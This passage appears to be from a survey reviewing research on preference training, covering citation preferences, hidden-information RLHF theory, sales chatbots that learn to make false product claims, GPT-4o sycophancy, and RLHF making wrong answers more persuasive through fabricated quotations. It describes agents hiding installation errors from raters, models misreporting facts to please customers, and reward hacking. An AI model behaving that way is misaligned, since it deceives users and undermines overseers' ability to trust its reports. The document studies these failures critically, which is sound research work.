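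Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones and may respond to the presence of citations alone. That fits the numbers, and it would be unsurprising if few people opened the links. But length could produce the same pattern. Even if users cared only about length, both kinds of citations would have a positive weight, because longer answers make more claims and so tend to contain more of both. The paper doesn't report a control for length in this regression.

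The labels are uncertain too. Experts checked some of them, but the paper gives no error rate. When the researchers inspected links labeled "irrelevant", they found that some sources were loosely related and some claims went only slightly beyond the page's content. A user who opened such a page might still have found it helpful.

More citations can also accompany better research. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests when set to draw on more search results and 57.6% at the medium setting. It also cited more sources and wrote more at the higher setting. A separate test on a general chat site compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, with the citations hidden. Users showed no overall preference, but they preferred the version with search for factual questions. So people may like cited answers partly for the information that comes with the citations.

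Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, but a reward model learns from correlations whatever their cause. If one learned the weights 0.29 and 0.27 exactly, optimal training with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply an answer's odds over another by about 18 if it were one unit ahead in supporting citations, and by about 15 if it were one unit ahead in irrelevant citations. Training would therefore do little to teach the policy to find the right source, because irrelevant citations would be rewarded nearly as much as supporting ones.

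### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

People judging scientific answers produced the opposite result. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two existing datasets. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons among 23 models, made by 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied 169 comparisons of two models, made by annotators with doctoral-level training.

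The analysis separates the number of citations from their diversity. If source $s$ receives a share $q_s$ of an answer's citations, the diversity score adds up the following over every source the answer cites:

$$H = \sum_{s} q_s \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s}$$

An answer that cites one source five times has a diversity of 0. An answer that cites five sources once each scores 2.32, and citing each of them twice does not change the score.

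The regression then estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on one feature grows by a standard deviation and the other features stay fixed. On SciArena, greater diversity raised the chance by 1.8 percentage points, more citations lowered it by 3.5, and length had no significant effect. On ResearchQA, greater diversity raised it by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5. Greater length raised it by 21.4 points, the largest effect in either dataset, so expert judges don't reliably ignore length. The ResearchQA annotators also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points.

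### Why the two studies might disagree

The table sets the studies side by side.

| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Members of the public | Researchers | Doctoral-level annotators |
| Questions | Their own, on any subject | Scientific | Scientific |
| Search results | Each assistant searched for itself | Same for both answers | Same for both answers |
| Could judges open the sources? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
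| Control for length in the citation analysis | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Control for citation diversity | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| More citations | Preferred | Dispreferred | Dispreferred |
| Longer answers | Preferred | No significant effect | Preferred |

Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a researcher may know the cited papers and notice when four of them add nothing. Access to the sources can't explain much by itself, because Search Arena's citations were clickable too. The number of people who clicked them may differ between the two studies, but neither reports it.

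The controls could matter as much as the judges. Hou and colleagues hold source diversity constant, so their negative result applies to extra citations that don't make the sources more varied, such as citing the same five papers again. In Search Arena, an answer with more citations probably drew on more sources as well. Adding new sources raises both citation count and diversity, which the scientific study measures separately. An answer one standard deviation higher on both would lose about 2 points on SciArena but gain about 5 on ResearchQA, so the combined effect differs even between the two scientific datasets.

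The most important difference may be how the models got their sources. In Search Arena, an answer with more citations often came from an assistant that had read more pages. In the scientific datasets, both models had the same documents, so extra citations did not indicate more research. People with the same tastes could therefore prefer more citations in Search Arena and fewer in the scientific datasets.

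These explanations are compatible, and we can't rank them from the existing data. Reanalysing the Search Arena votes with controls for length and diversity would be an easy first step. A proper test would show people the same answer with its citations intact, removed or pointing to the wrong pages, and record which links they opened.

### AI judges and damaged references

Hou and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on four AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters. The judges were given the same pairs of answers that people had judged, but not the cited sources. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers who had rated the answers, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, penalised additional citations by 12.8 points and Llama penalised them by 2.1, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant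 preference about the number. All except Skywork also favoured longer answers, by 9 to 11 points. On ResearchQA, people had penalised mismatched reference lists, but none of the four judges clearly did.

The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. They changed the publication years to future dates or to wrong past ones, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses so that each title had the wrong link. The first three changes made every judge less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

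A scrambled title is reasonable grounds for suspicion because the model may have invented the source. But a judge that can't open links will usually miss a well-formatted reference that leads to the wrong page, the fault that matters most to a reader trying to check a claim. Wrong past years also lower an answer's score more than impossible future years do, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a judge looking for invalid references. Training on such verdicts could therefore teach a policy to format its reference lists well without making the citations more accurate.

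### Training models to put citations where people want them

Preference training can also teach a model where to put citations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 pairs. Participants favored medical sentences over those from every other category, choosing them between 57% and 76% of the time.

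Eleven language models matched these choices between 50% and 63% of the time. They were less likely than people to pick sentences containing numbers or personal names, but most were more likely to pick sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "citation needed", perhaps because the tag is common in their training data. Llama 70B chose tagged sentences 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people.

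Ando and Harada then trained five of the models with DPO on about 1,200 pairs and tested them on the rest. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% relative to each model's starting level. Llama 1B gained the most, 11.8%, which took it from chance (50%) to about 56%. Llama 3B and Mistral Large improved by 9.1% and 9.7%, but Llama 70B and Mistral Small got slightly worse. They call the gains consistent, which doesn't fit the results, since two of the five models declined.

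These scores are hard to judge because only one person labelled each pair, so we don't know how often two people would agree. A model that scores 62% has little room to improve if two people would agree on 65% of pairs, but a lot if they would agree on 90%.

The training also covers only whether a sentence should have a citation, not whether the source supports it. People most wanted citations for medical claims, and they often wanted them for claims with numbers. A model that had learned these preferences would be especially likely to cite a source for the statement that ten minutes of boiling removes most of the lead from water, since it is a medical claim with a number. Unless another part of the training checks what the source says, the citation would make readers more likely to believe the only sentence in the answer that could hurt them.

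## When raters cannot see whether an answer is true

A rater who doesn't open the public-health page cited in the long answer has to guess whether it supports the claim about boiling. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when a model is trained on guesses like this. They focus mainly on assistants that browse the web or run software out of the user's sight, but the same problem arises when visible work takes too long to check.

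### Judging what probably happened

Suppose a rater compares two answers about lead pipes, a long one that is dangerously wrong and a short, hedged one that is correct. A correct answer is worth 10 points and a dangerously wrong one −10. If the rater is 90% sure that the long answer is correct, its expected value to the rater is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. If the rater is only 80% sure of the short answer, its expected value is 6 points. Given those beliefs, it is sensible for the rater to pick the long answer.

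To put this in general terms, write $\tau$ for everything that happened, $o(\tau)$ for the part that the rater sees, and $G(\tau)$ for the true value of the result. The rater's belief $B$ gives a probability to each course of events $\tau'$ that might lie behind what they see. The value they assign is then

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

which is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between two results according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ as the reward. An ordinary reward model takes those choices at face value, so with enough comparisons it learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$. The argument also covers DPO.

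A policy's true value, $J$, is the average of $G$ over everything the policy does. Its apparent value, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, is the same average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and training selects the policy with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Raters can overestimate or underestimate a result. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ falls short of $G$. Each is zero otherwise.

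A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more on average than they do the truly best policy, and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less on average than they do the best policy, but it is actually worse. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. An overjustifying policy gives raters useful information but sacrifices too much performance to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole one-hour meeting going through last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to discuss what to do next.

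Their main theorem concerns cases in which the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The policy that training selects must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any single result, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G$, so for a policy's averages

$$\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^- = J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J$$

The selected policy looks better to raters than the truly best policy but is worse, so its apparent quality minus its true quality is larger. This can happen only if raters overestimate the selected policy more or underestimate it less.

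### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

In their first example, an AI agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that the log shows whether it succeeded. It can also install CUDA with error messages suppressed, or stop after the drivers. The drivers earn 1 point and CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses $c$ more, because the user would rather know about it.

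A log that confirms the drivers and mentions nothing else could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability of $s$, the silent log is worth $1 - s(5 + c)$ to them. A log that openly records a failure is worth −4. Silence therefore scores better whenever

$$s < \frac{5}{5 + c}$$

If $c$ is 1, the threshold is 83%. A rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that the silent log conceals a failure will still prefer it to an honest error message, so hiding errors can be rewarded even when the rater strongly suspects it.

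The table gives the value of each policy when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and $c$ is 1.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

When suspicion is 50%, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. When it is 90%, training selects the honest attempt, which is also the best policy.

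A rater's suspicion stops helping when the installation is unlikely to work. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, because stopping is worth 1 point and an honest attempt is worth −2.5. But a rater with 90% suspicion values the silent log that stopping leaves at −4.4, so training selects overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation with full logging to prove it has nothing to hide. If the rater is more trusting, training selects hiding errors instead. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because an agent that hides errors leaves the same silent log when the installation fails and a visible success when it works.

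The second example is closer to apparent thoroughness. The agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and should then install NumPy, a package for numerical work worth 5 more. The attempt again has a 50% chance of success, and a failure loses 1 point. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can instead produce a verbose log that proves its success, but the user doesn't want to see one, and it lowers the score by 1 point. Here the rater's trust is the probability they assign to a successful installation when the log shows nothing.

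| Policy | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy with the default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop after Python | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

A rater whose trust is above 30% rewards the agent for taking no further action, and one whose trust is below 30% rewards it for producing the verbose log. Quiet installation is the best policy, but it doesn't get the highest rating at any level of trust, because raters can see when it fails, while a successful installation looks like doing nothing.

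By assumption, everything in the example's verbose log is accurate, and its only fault is that it doesn't help the user. With real answers, someone has to judge how much the detail helps the user before calling it overjustification.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds in small simulations, learning the reward from a simulated rater's choices over 28 pairs of outcomes. The agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the formula predicted, but in the NumPy example the prediction was wrong at four of the settings they tried. The simulations used no language model, so they confirm the algebra but can't show how common either failure is in practice.

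### When the problem disappears

The theorem allows the rater's beliefs, $B$, to be any probability distribution, accurate or not. The other assumptions are stricter: the same events always produce the same log, comparisons are unlimited, and training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues also admit that real people don't calculate expected values, though they expect this to make the problem no better. The theorem doesn't bound or estimate the size of the loss. Overestimation also isn't always harmful. In one of their examples, raters overestimate a policy that is still the best one available.

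The problem disappears if raters see everything that matters. It also disappears if they know exactly how the policy behaves and reason perfectly, because their overestimates and underestimates then cancel out on average. In the CUDA example, an agent that always tries the installation and hides errors produces a silent log only when the installation fails. A rater who knew this would treat every silent log as a failure, so hiding errors would no longer improve the agent's rating. Lang and colleagues call this second case unrealistic. The policy also changes during training, so what raters have learned about its behavior goes out of date.

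Sometimes no set of rater preferences will lead training to the best action. Suppose raters can't tell a better outcome from a worse one, and the action that usually leads to the better one sometimes leads to a third outcome that they can recognise. If they prefer the two outcomes that look the same, training selects the action that always leads to the worse one, because it never produces the third. If they prefer the third, training favours actions that produce it.

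Another approach is to build the raters' beliefs into the reward model, which could then infer $G$ from $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$. This works only if the raters' choices are compatible with a single $G$, apart from a constant. That condition holds in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA one. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices don't show how raters value those two cases. Across four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The version with the correct beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

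Small mistakes in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in $G$, if $G$ can be recovered at all. But someone has to specify what raters believe, and raters don't form a belief about every line of a long log. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the few features that affect the reward, an idea that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes up. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the same gap between observed and true value for AI agents whose evaluators don't have time to review everything the agents do.

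### A shopping assistant trained on satisfaction

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested what happens when a language model learns from customers who can't check its claims. The models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Each model acted as a shop's chatbot and had a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. The customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

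Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the shop whose service it rated more satisfactory, before it was shown whether the product had the required feature. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons. To check the simulated customer's choices, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, which is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample.

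In the later experiment, Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The chatbot's table listed the cheapest product as having the required feature in one version, listed it as lacking the feature in another, and had no information about the feature in the third. A customer would most like to hear that the cheapest product has the feature. The table below gives the share of answers claiming that it did.

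| Chatbot's information | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, the Llama 3 chatbot usually told customers what they wanted to hear, even when its own information contradicted it. With the three versions equally common, these rates imply that its table supported 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. Some unsupported claims may have been true by chance, since something listed as "not specified" could still be present.

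Liang and colleagues also conclude that training amplifies deception more when the truth is unknown, but that depends on how one measures the change. For Llama 3, positive claims rose by 64 percentage points when the table left the feature out and by 56 when it recorded that the feature was absent. The odds also rose more when the feature was left out. But the rate of positive claims grew almost sixfold when the table recorded the absence, compared with roughly fourfold when it left the feature out. By any of these measures, the model made far more positive claims to customers after training, even when the table explicitly recorded that the feature was absent.

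This closely resembles deceptive inflation. The false claims raised the simulated customer's opinion of the chatbot, and after training more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating of 5. The criteria for that rating included accurate information, which the customer could not check. In the earlier paper, Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from Lang and colleagues' because their own involves predicting future outcomes. But whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the conversation begins, so hidden information is enough to explain the result.

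The researchers measured the advice's value to customers on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. When Llama 2 7B was trained on immediate feedback, its customers averaged −0.71 with PPO and −0.51 with DPO, both worse than if they had bought nothing.

Real people were disappointed too. About 100 participants rated a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B chatbot 3.74 out of 5 on average right after the conversation. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. No group in this part of the study used the original model, so it's unclear how much of the disappointment came from training, although a chatbot trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes did much better.

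### Measuring indifference to truth

A chatbot might make more false claims because training has confused it about the products, or because its claims no longer depend on what its internal probabilities indicate. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues asked each model directly whether a product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then compared this internal belief, $p$, with the claim in the chatbot's answer to the customer, $y$, which is 1 if the answer says yes and 0 if it says no. Their Bullshit Index is

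$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \big|r(p, y)\big|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The name borrows the term from Harry Frankfurt that DeVilling also applied to language models.

A model might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four products having a feature. If it claims that the first two have the feature and the last two don't, the correlation between its beliefs and claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also claims that the third has the feature, the index rises to 0.35, although its beliefs haven't changed. An honest mistake leaves the index low, because the claim still follows the belief. Systematic lying also leaves the index low, but it makes the correlation strongly negative, so one has to check the sign as well.

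The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model made positive claims much more often even where its internal probability was low, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth without becoming much more confused about it. This resembles the split between internal probabilities and stated confidence in other models. However, the measurement is rough because the question about beliefs allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model could not indicate that its table left the feature out. The researchers also acknowledge that the probability of one word may not capture everything a model represents about its uncertainty.

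The index can mislead outside this experiment. On a separate set of scenarios, GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o mini 0.952, which the paper interprets as substantial indifference to truth. But this test included only scenarios with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund, and measured whether the model believed in the drawback and disclosed it. A perfectly honest model would believe in and disclose every drawback, leaving no variation from which to calculate a correlation. With very little variation, the index can be near 1 even for an honest model. The table of results also lists correlations of −0.13 and −0.48 for the two models, which would give indices of 0.87 and 0.52, probably because the decimal points in the correlations are misplaced.

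### How far the result extends

The experiment used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, small models from 2023 and 2024, and rewarded them only for a customer's satisfaction at the end of a sales conversation. Commercial developers combine many rewards, including some for accuracy. The experiment shows that this kind of feedback can make a model deceive people, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to assistants in general use.

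Even for these models, the effect was much weaker outside the shopping scenarios. Liang and colleagues counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. After training, these rose by 27% to 58% in the shopping scenarios, but by only 8% to 10% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios where assistants gave advice or recommended products and services. Llama 3 8B's accuracy at spotting invented answers to questions fell from 57% to 50%, while its score for dialogue hardly changed.

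The counts of misleading language are also less reliable than the figures for false claims. An AI judge produced both. For the claims, it only had to identify whether the chatbot had said yes, no or something uncertain, and the researchers already knew the right answer. Deciding whether a sentence is empty rhetoric is far more subjective. When ten people judged each of 30 answers, their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority isn't a firm standard when individuals disagree this much.

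In a follow-up study, people saw the AI judge's reasoning first and agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time. The researchers concede that seeing the reasoning probably swayed the participants. The same caution applies to the finding that paltering became the most harmful of the four after training, because the AI judge identified the paltering.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what gets rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes versions of a model that were trained to hold different beliefs about their grader. An early checkpoint broke an explicit promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A later checkpoint showed a much larger gap, but its rate fell to 9% when it believed honesty was rewarded,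 so further training had not made the model dishonest in general.

### Feedback from raters and feedback from users

The simulated shoppers resembled users more than raters. A user judges answers to their own question, knows what they wanted, and may eventually find out whether the answer worked. But most people who click a thumbs-up button do so long before they could find out, and nobody has told them to check the facts first. As Lang and colleagues point out, a ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it.

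A rater judges answers to other people's questions and may misunderstand what those people wanted. But a developer can choose raters with relevant knowledge, pay them to spend longer and show them information that users don't have. In the shopping experiment, giving the judge the table of product features would have exposed the false claims immediately. No such table exists for most questions people ask a chatbot, and a rater without one is in much the same position as the customer.

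An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.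 OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed. If the explanation is right, other rewards had been limiting the model's tendency to please users, a limit that was missing from the shopping chatbots' training.

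## Does this training make wrong answers more convincing?

The simulated shoppers never saw the table of product features. Wen and colleagues tested real people who could see the evidence, either a passage to read or a program to run, but had only a few minutes to use it. Their main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. This rate covers only wrong answers, so it can't rise simply because the model is right more often. It therefore separates an answer's merit from its appearance better than a preference vote does.

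The rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after training, and other researchers have treated this as a finding about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, describes a "performance illusion" inherent in standard pipelines. A second team has since found faults in the training code that make that interpretation hard to defend.

### Tasks, rewards and raters

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

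The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate existing answers and arguments, and DeepSeek Coder 7B to imitate correct programs. They then trained these starting models with PPO on three different rewards:

- for reading, a task-specific reward model that learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study, where the evaluators had no time limit
- also for reading, a general reward model that learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a voting website that works like Search Arena
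- for programming, the fixed rule of passing the two easiest tests

The programming experiment therefore involved no learned preferences. Its rule resembled the raters' habits, but strictly speaking the experiment tested what happens when a model trains against a weak automatic check.

The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The programming raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The team had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dismissed those who did badly in training, agreed blindly with the model or cheated, so the remaining raters were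 probably more careful than most. They judged outputs for 250 questions per dataset without knowing which model had written them, and the whole study took 150 hours.

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Both groups also stated their confidence, but only the students' pay depended on it. Students earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% and $2 for "unsure". A wrong verdict paid $2 at 75% and $1 at 100%. A student who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure", so claiming certainty always paid best. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities. After the model's training, readers approved more wrong arguments at 100% confidence, though they had no financial reason to choose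 100% over 75%. Students approved more wrong programs mainly at 75%, but their pay scheme makes that weak evidence of what they believed. The verdicts are more reliable than the confidence levels because neither scheme paid more for approving than for rejecting.

### Approval without correctness

The table compares the raters' verdicts before and after training. Approval is the share of all answers that raters accepted, and the error rate includes both wrong answers they accepted and right answers they didn't accept.

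| Reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward. If we treat correctness as constant, the first two columns imply that raters accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong answers per hundred. With the task-specific reward, raters also rejected about 5 more right answers per hundred. Their final error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, even though they had the passage. Part of that error rate comes from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection.

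The false positive rates come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which keeps the comparison fair. The sampling procedure yields about 100 such questions per experiment. With that many independent judgments, chance alone could move the difference by about 13 points either way, so the rises are real but their size is uncertain. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people don't explain the rises. The programming result is the least secure (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten students.

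The raters did not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers, either. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true reward, given only for correct answers, and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the effect, and the choice of reward matters. In the reading task, though, the control lowered persuasiveness because nothing rewarded the model for writing a good argument. Its arguments were poor, and raters often chose "unsure".

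### Invented quotations and tidy logic

Both the starting model and the trained one made up evidence, but raters found the trained model's evidence more convincing. On a question about how open-access publishing affects journals, the starting model defended the wrong answer with general reasoning. The trained model defended the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including figures for how much open access would add to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

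The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because the quotation is accurate. It contradicted itself less, too. In one case, the starting model's response began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so the rater saw at once that something was wrong. The trained model's response defended the wrong answer throughout. Consistency is a merit in an argument, but here it does harm because it removes one of the few clues that a hurried reader could use.

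In programming, many of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote for them, even though students wrote the tests after training ended. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students relied on running tests instead of reading the code. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

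The false positive rate counts all wrong programs equally, though some are closer to correct than others. In another example, the trained model's faulty program passed 26.8% of the full tests and the starting model's passed none, so the student who approved the trained model's program had slightly more reason to. Wen and colleagues don't report how close to correct the wrong programs were on average, so some of the rise in the false positive rate could come from programs that were nearly right.

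The researchers also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect the wrong programs. A probe had previously scored 99.3% (50% is guessing) at detecting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when it saw a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. A detector built for deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that training has only made harder to see.

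### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the effect comes largely from bugs. They posted the re-examination on 1 December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a year after the original appeared at the same conference. They had planned to extend the work to AI feedback and began by using the original code to rerun the reading experiment with the general reward. The proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original.

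But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. They also tested the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released and found that it answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team hadn't known.

The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take 4,096 tokens, so much less cutting was necessary. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set did not, which meant the policy could only guess on those questions.

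The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper doesn't mention this. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, and the policy was given part of it, so a reader couldn't have worked out the true set-up from the table.

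Together, these faults leave training with little to reinforce except persuasiveness. According to the covariance formula for RLHF, training makes a feature more common when the feature correlates positively with reward. If the reward model can't detect what makes an answer correct, correctness can raise the reward only to the extent that correct answers happen to sound more plausible.

The second team then fixed the experiment. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read passages of that length, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from roughly 52% to 50%.

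This reversal doesn't isolate the cause, because the new prompts also describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. Invented quotations were among the main tactics in the original study, and ordinary preference training has no such checker. In a further run, the team kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly.

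Yet Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking was "already absent" in this run because accuracy no longer fell. This conflicts with their statement elsewhere that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking, since the text was missing in this run but, by their definition, there was no hacking. That definition requires accuracy to fall, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises while correctness stays about the same. A policy that earns more reward with accuracy near chance fits their description.

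### What the re-examination left out

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few experiments, since each repaired run occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes more or less convincing.

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Raters would then accept about 24 wrong answers per hundred before training and 20 after. The model would be safer to use overall, but each mistake would be harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues have good evidence against the original claim that training left correctness unchanged, but none on whether it made wrong answers more convincing, which was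 the other half of that claim.

They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward, but they see no reason why it would avoid the same faults, since its reward model was never given the passages either.

For programming, they only inspected the set-up. It cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. A model might learn to write dense code under that limit because longer code gets cut off, which would explain some of the tangled programs without any pressure to fool people. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the programming result, and they didn't rerun the experiment without the limits.

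### The original team's reply

The December 2025 post includes a reply from the original team, which makes three points.

The team says that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories do. That may well be true, but the amount of text removed matters more than whether any is removed. Cutting the last page of a long report usually leaves most questions answerable. A developer who discovered that nearly nine in ten training questions had become unanswerable would remove them or shorten the passages sensibly. The task also forced the model to choose an answer when it should have said that it lacked the information.

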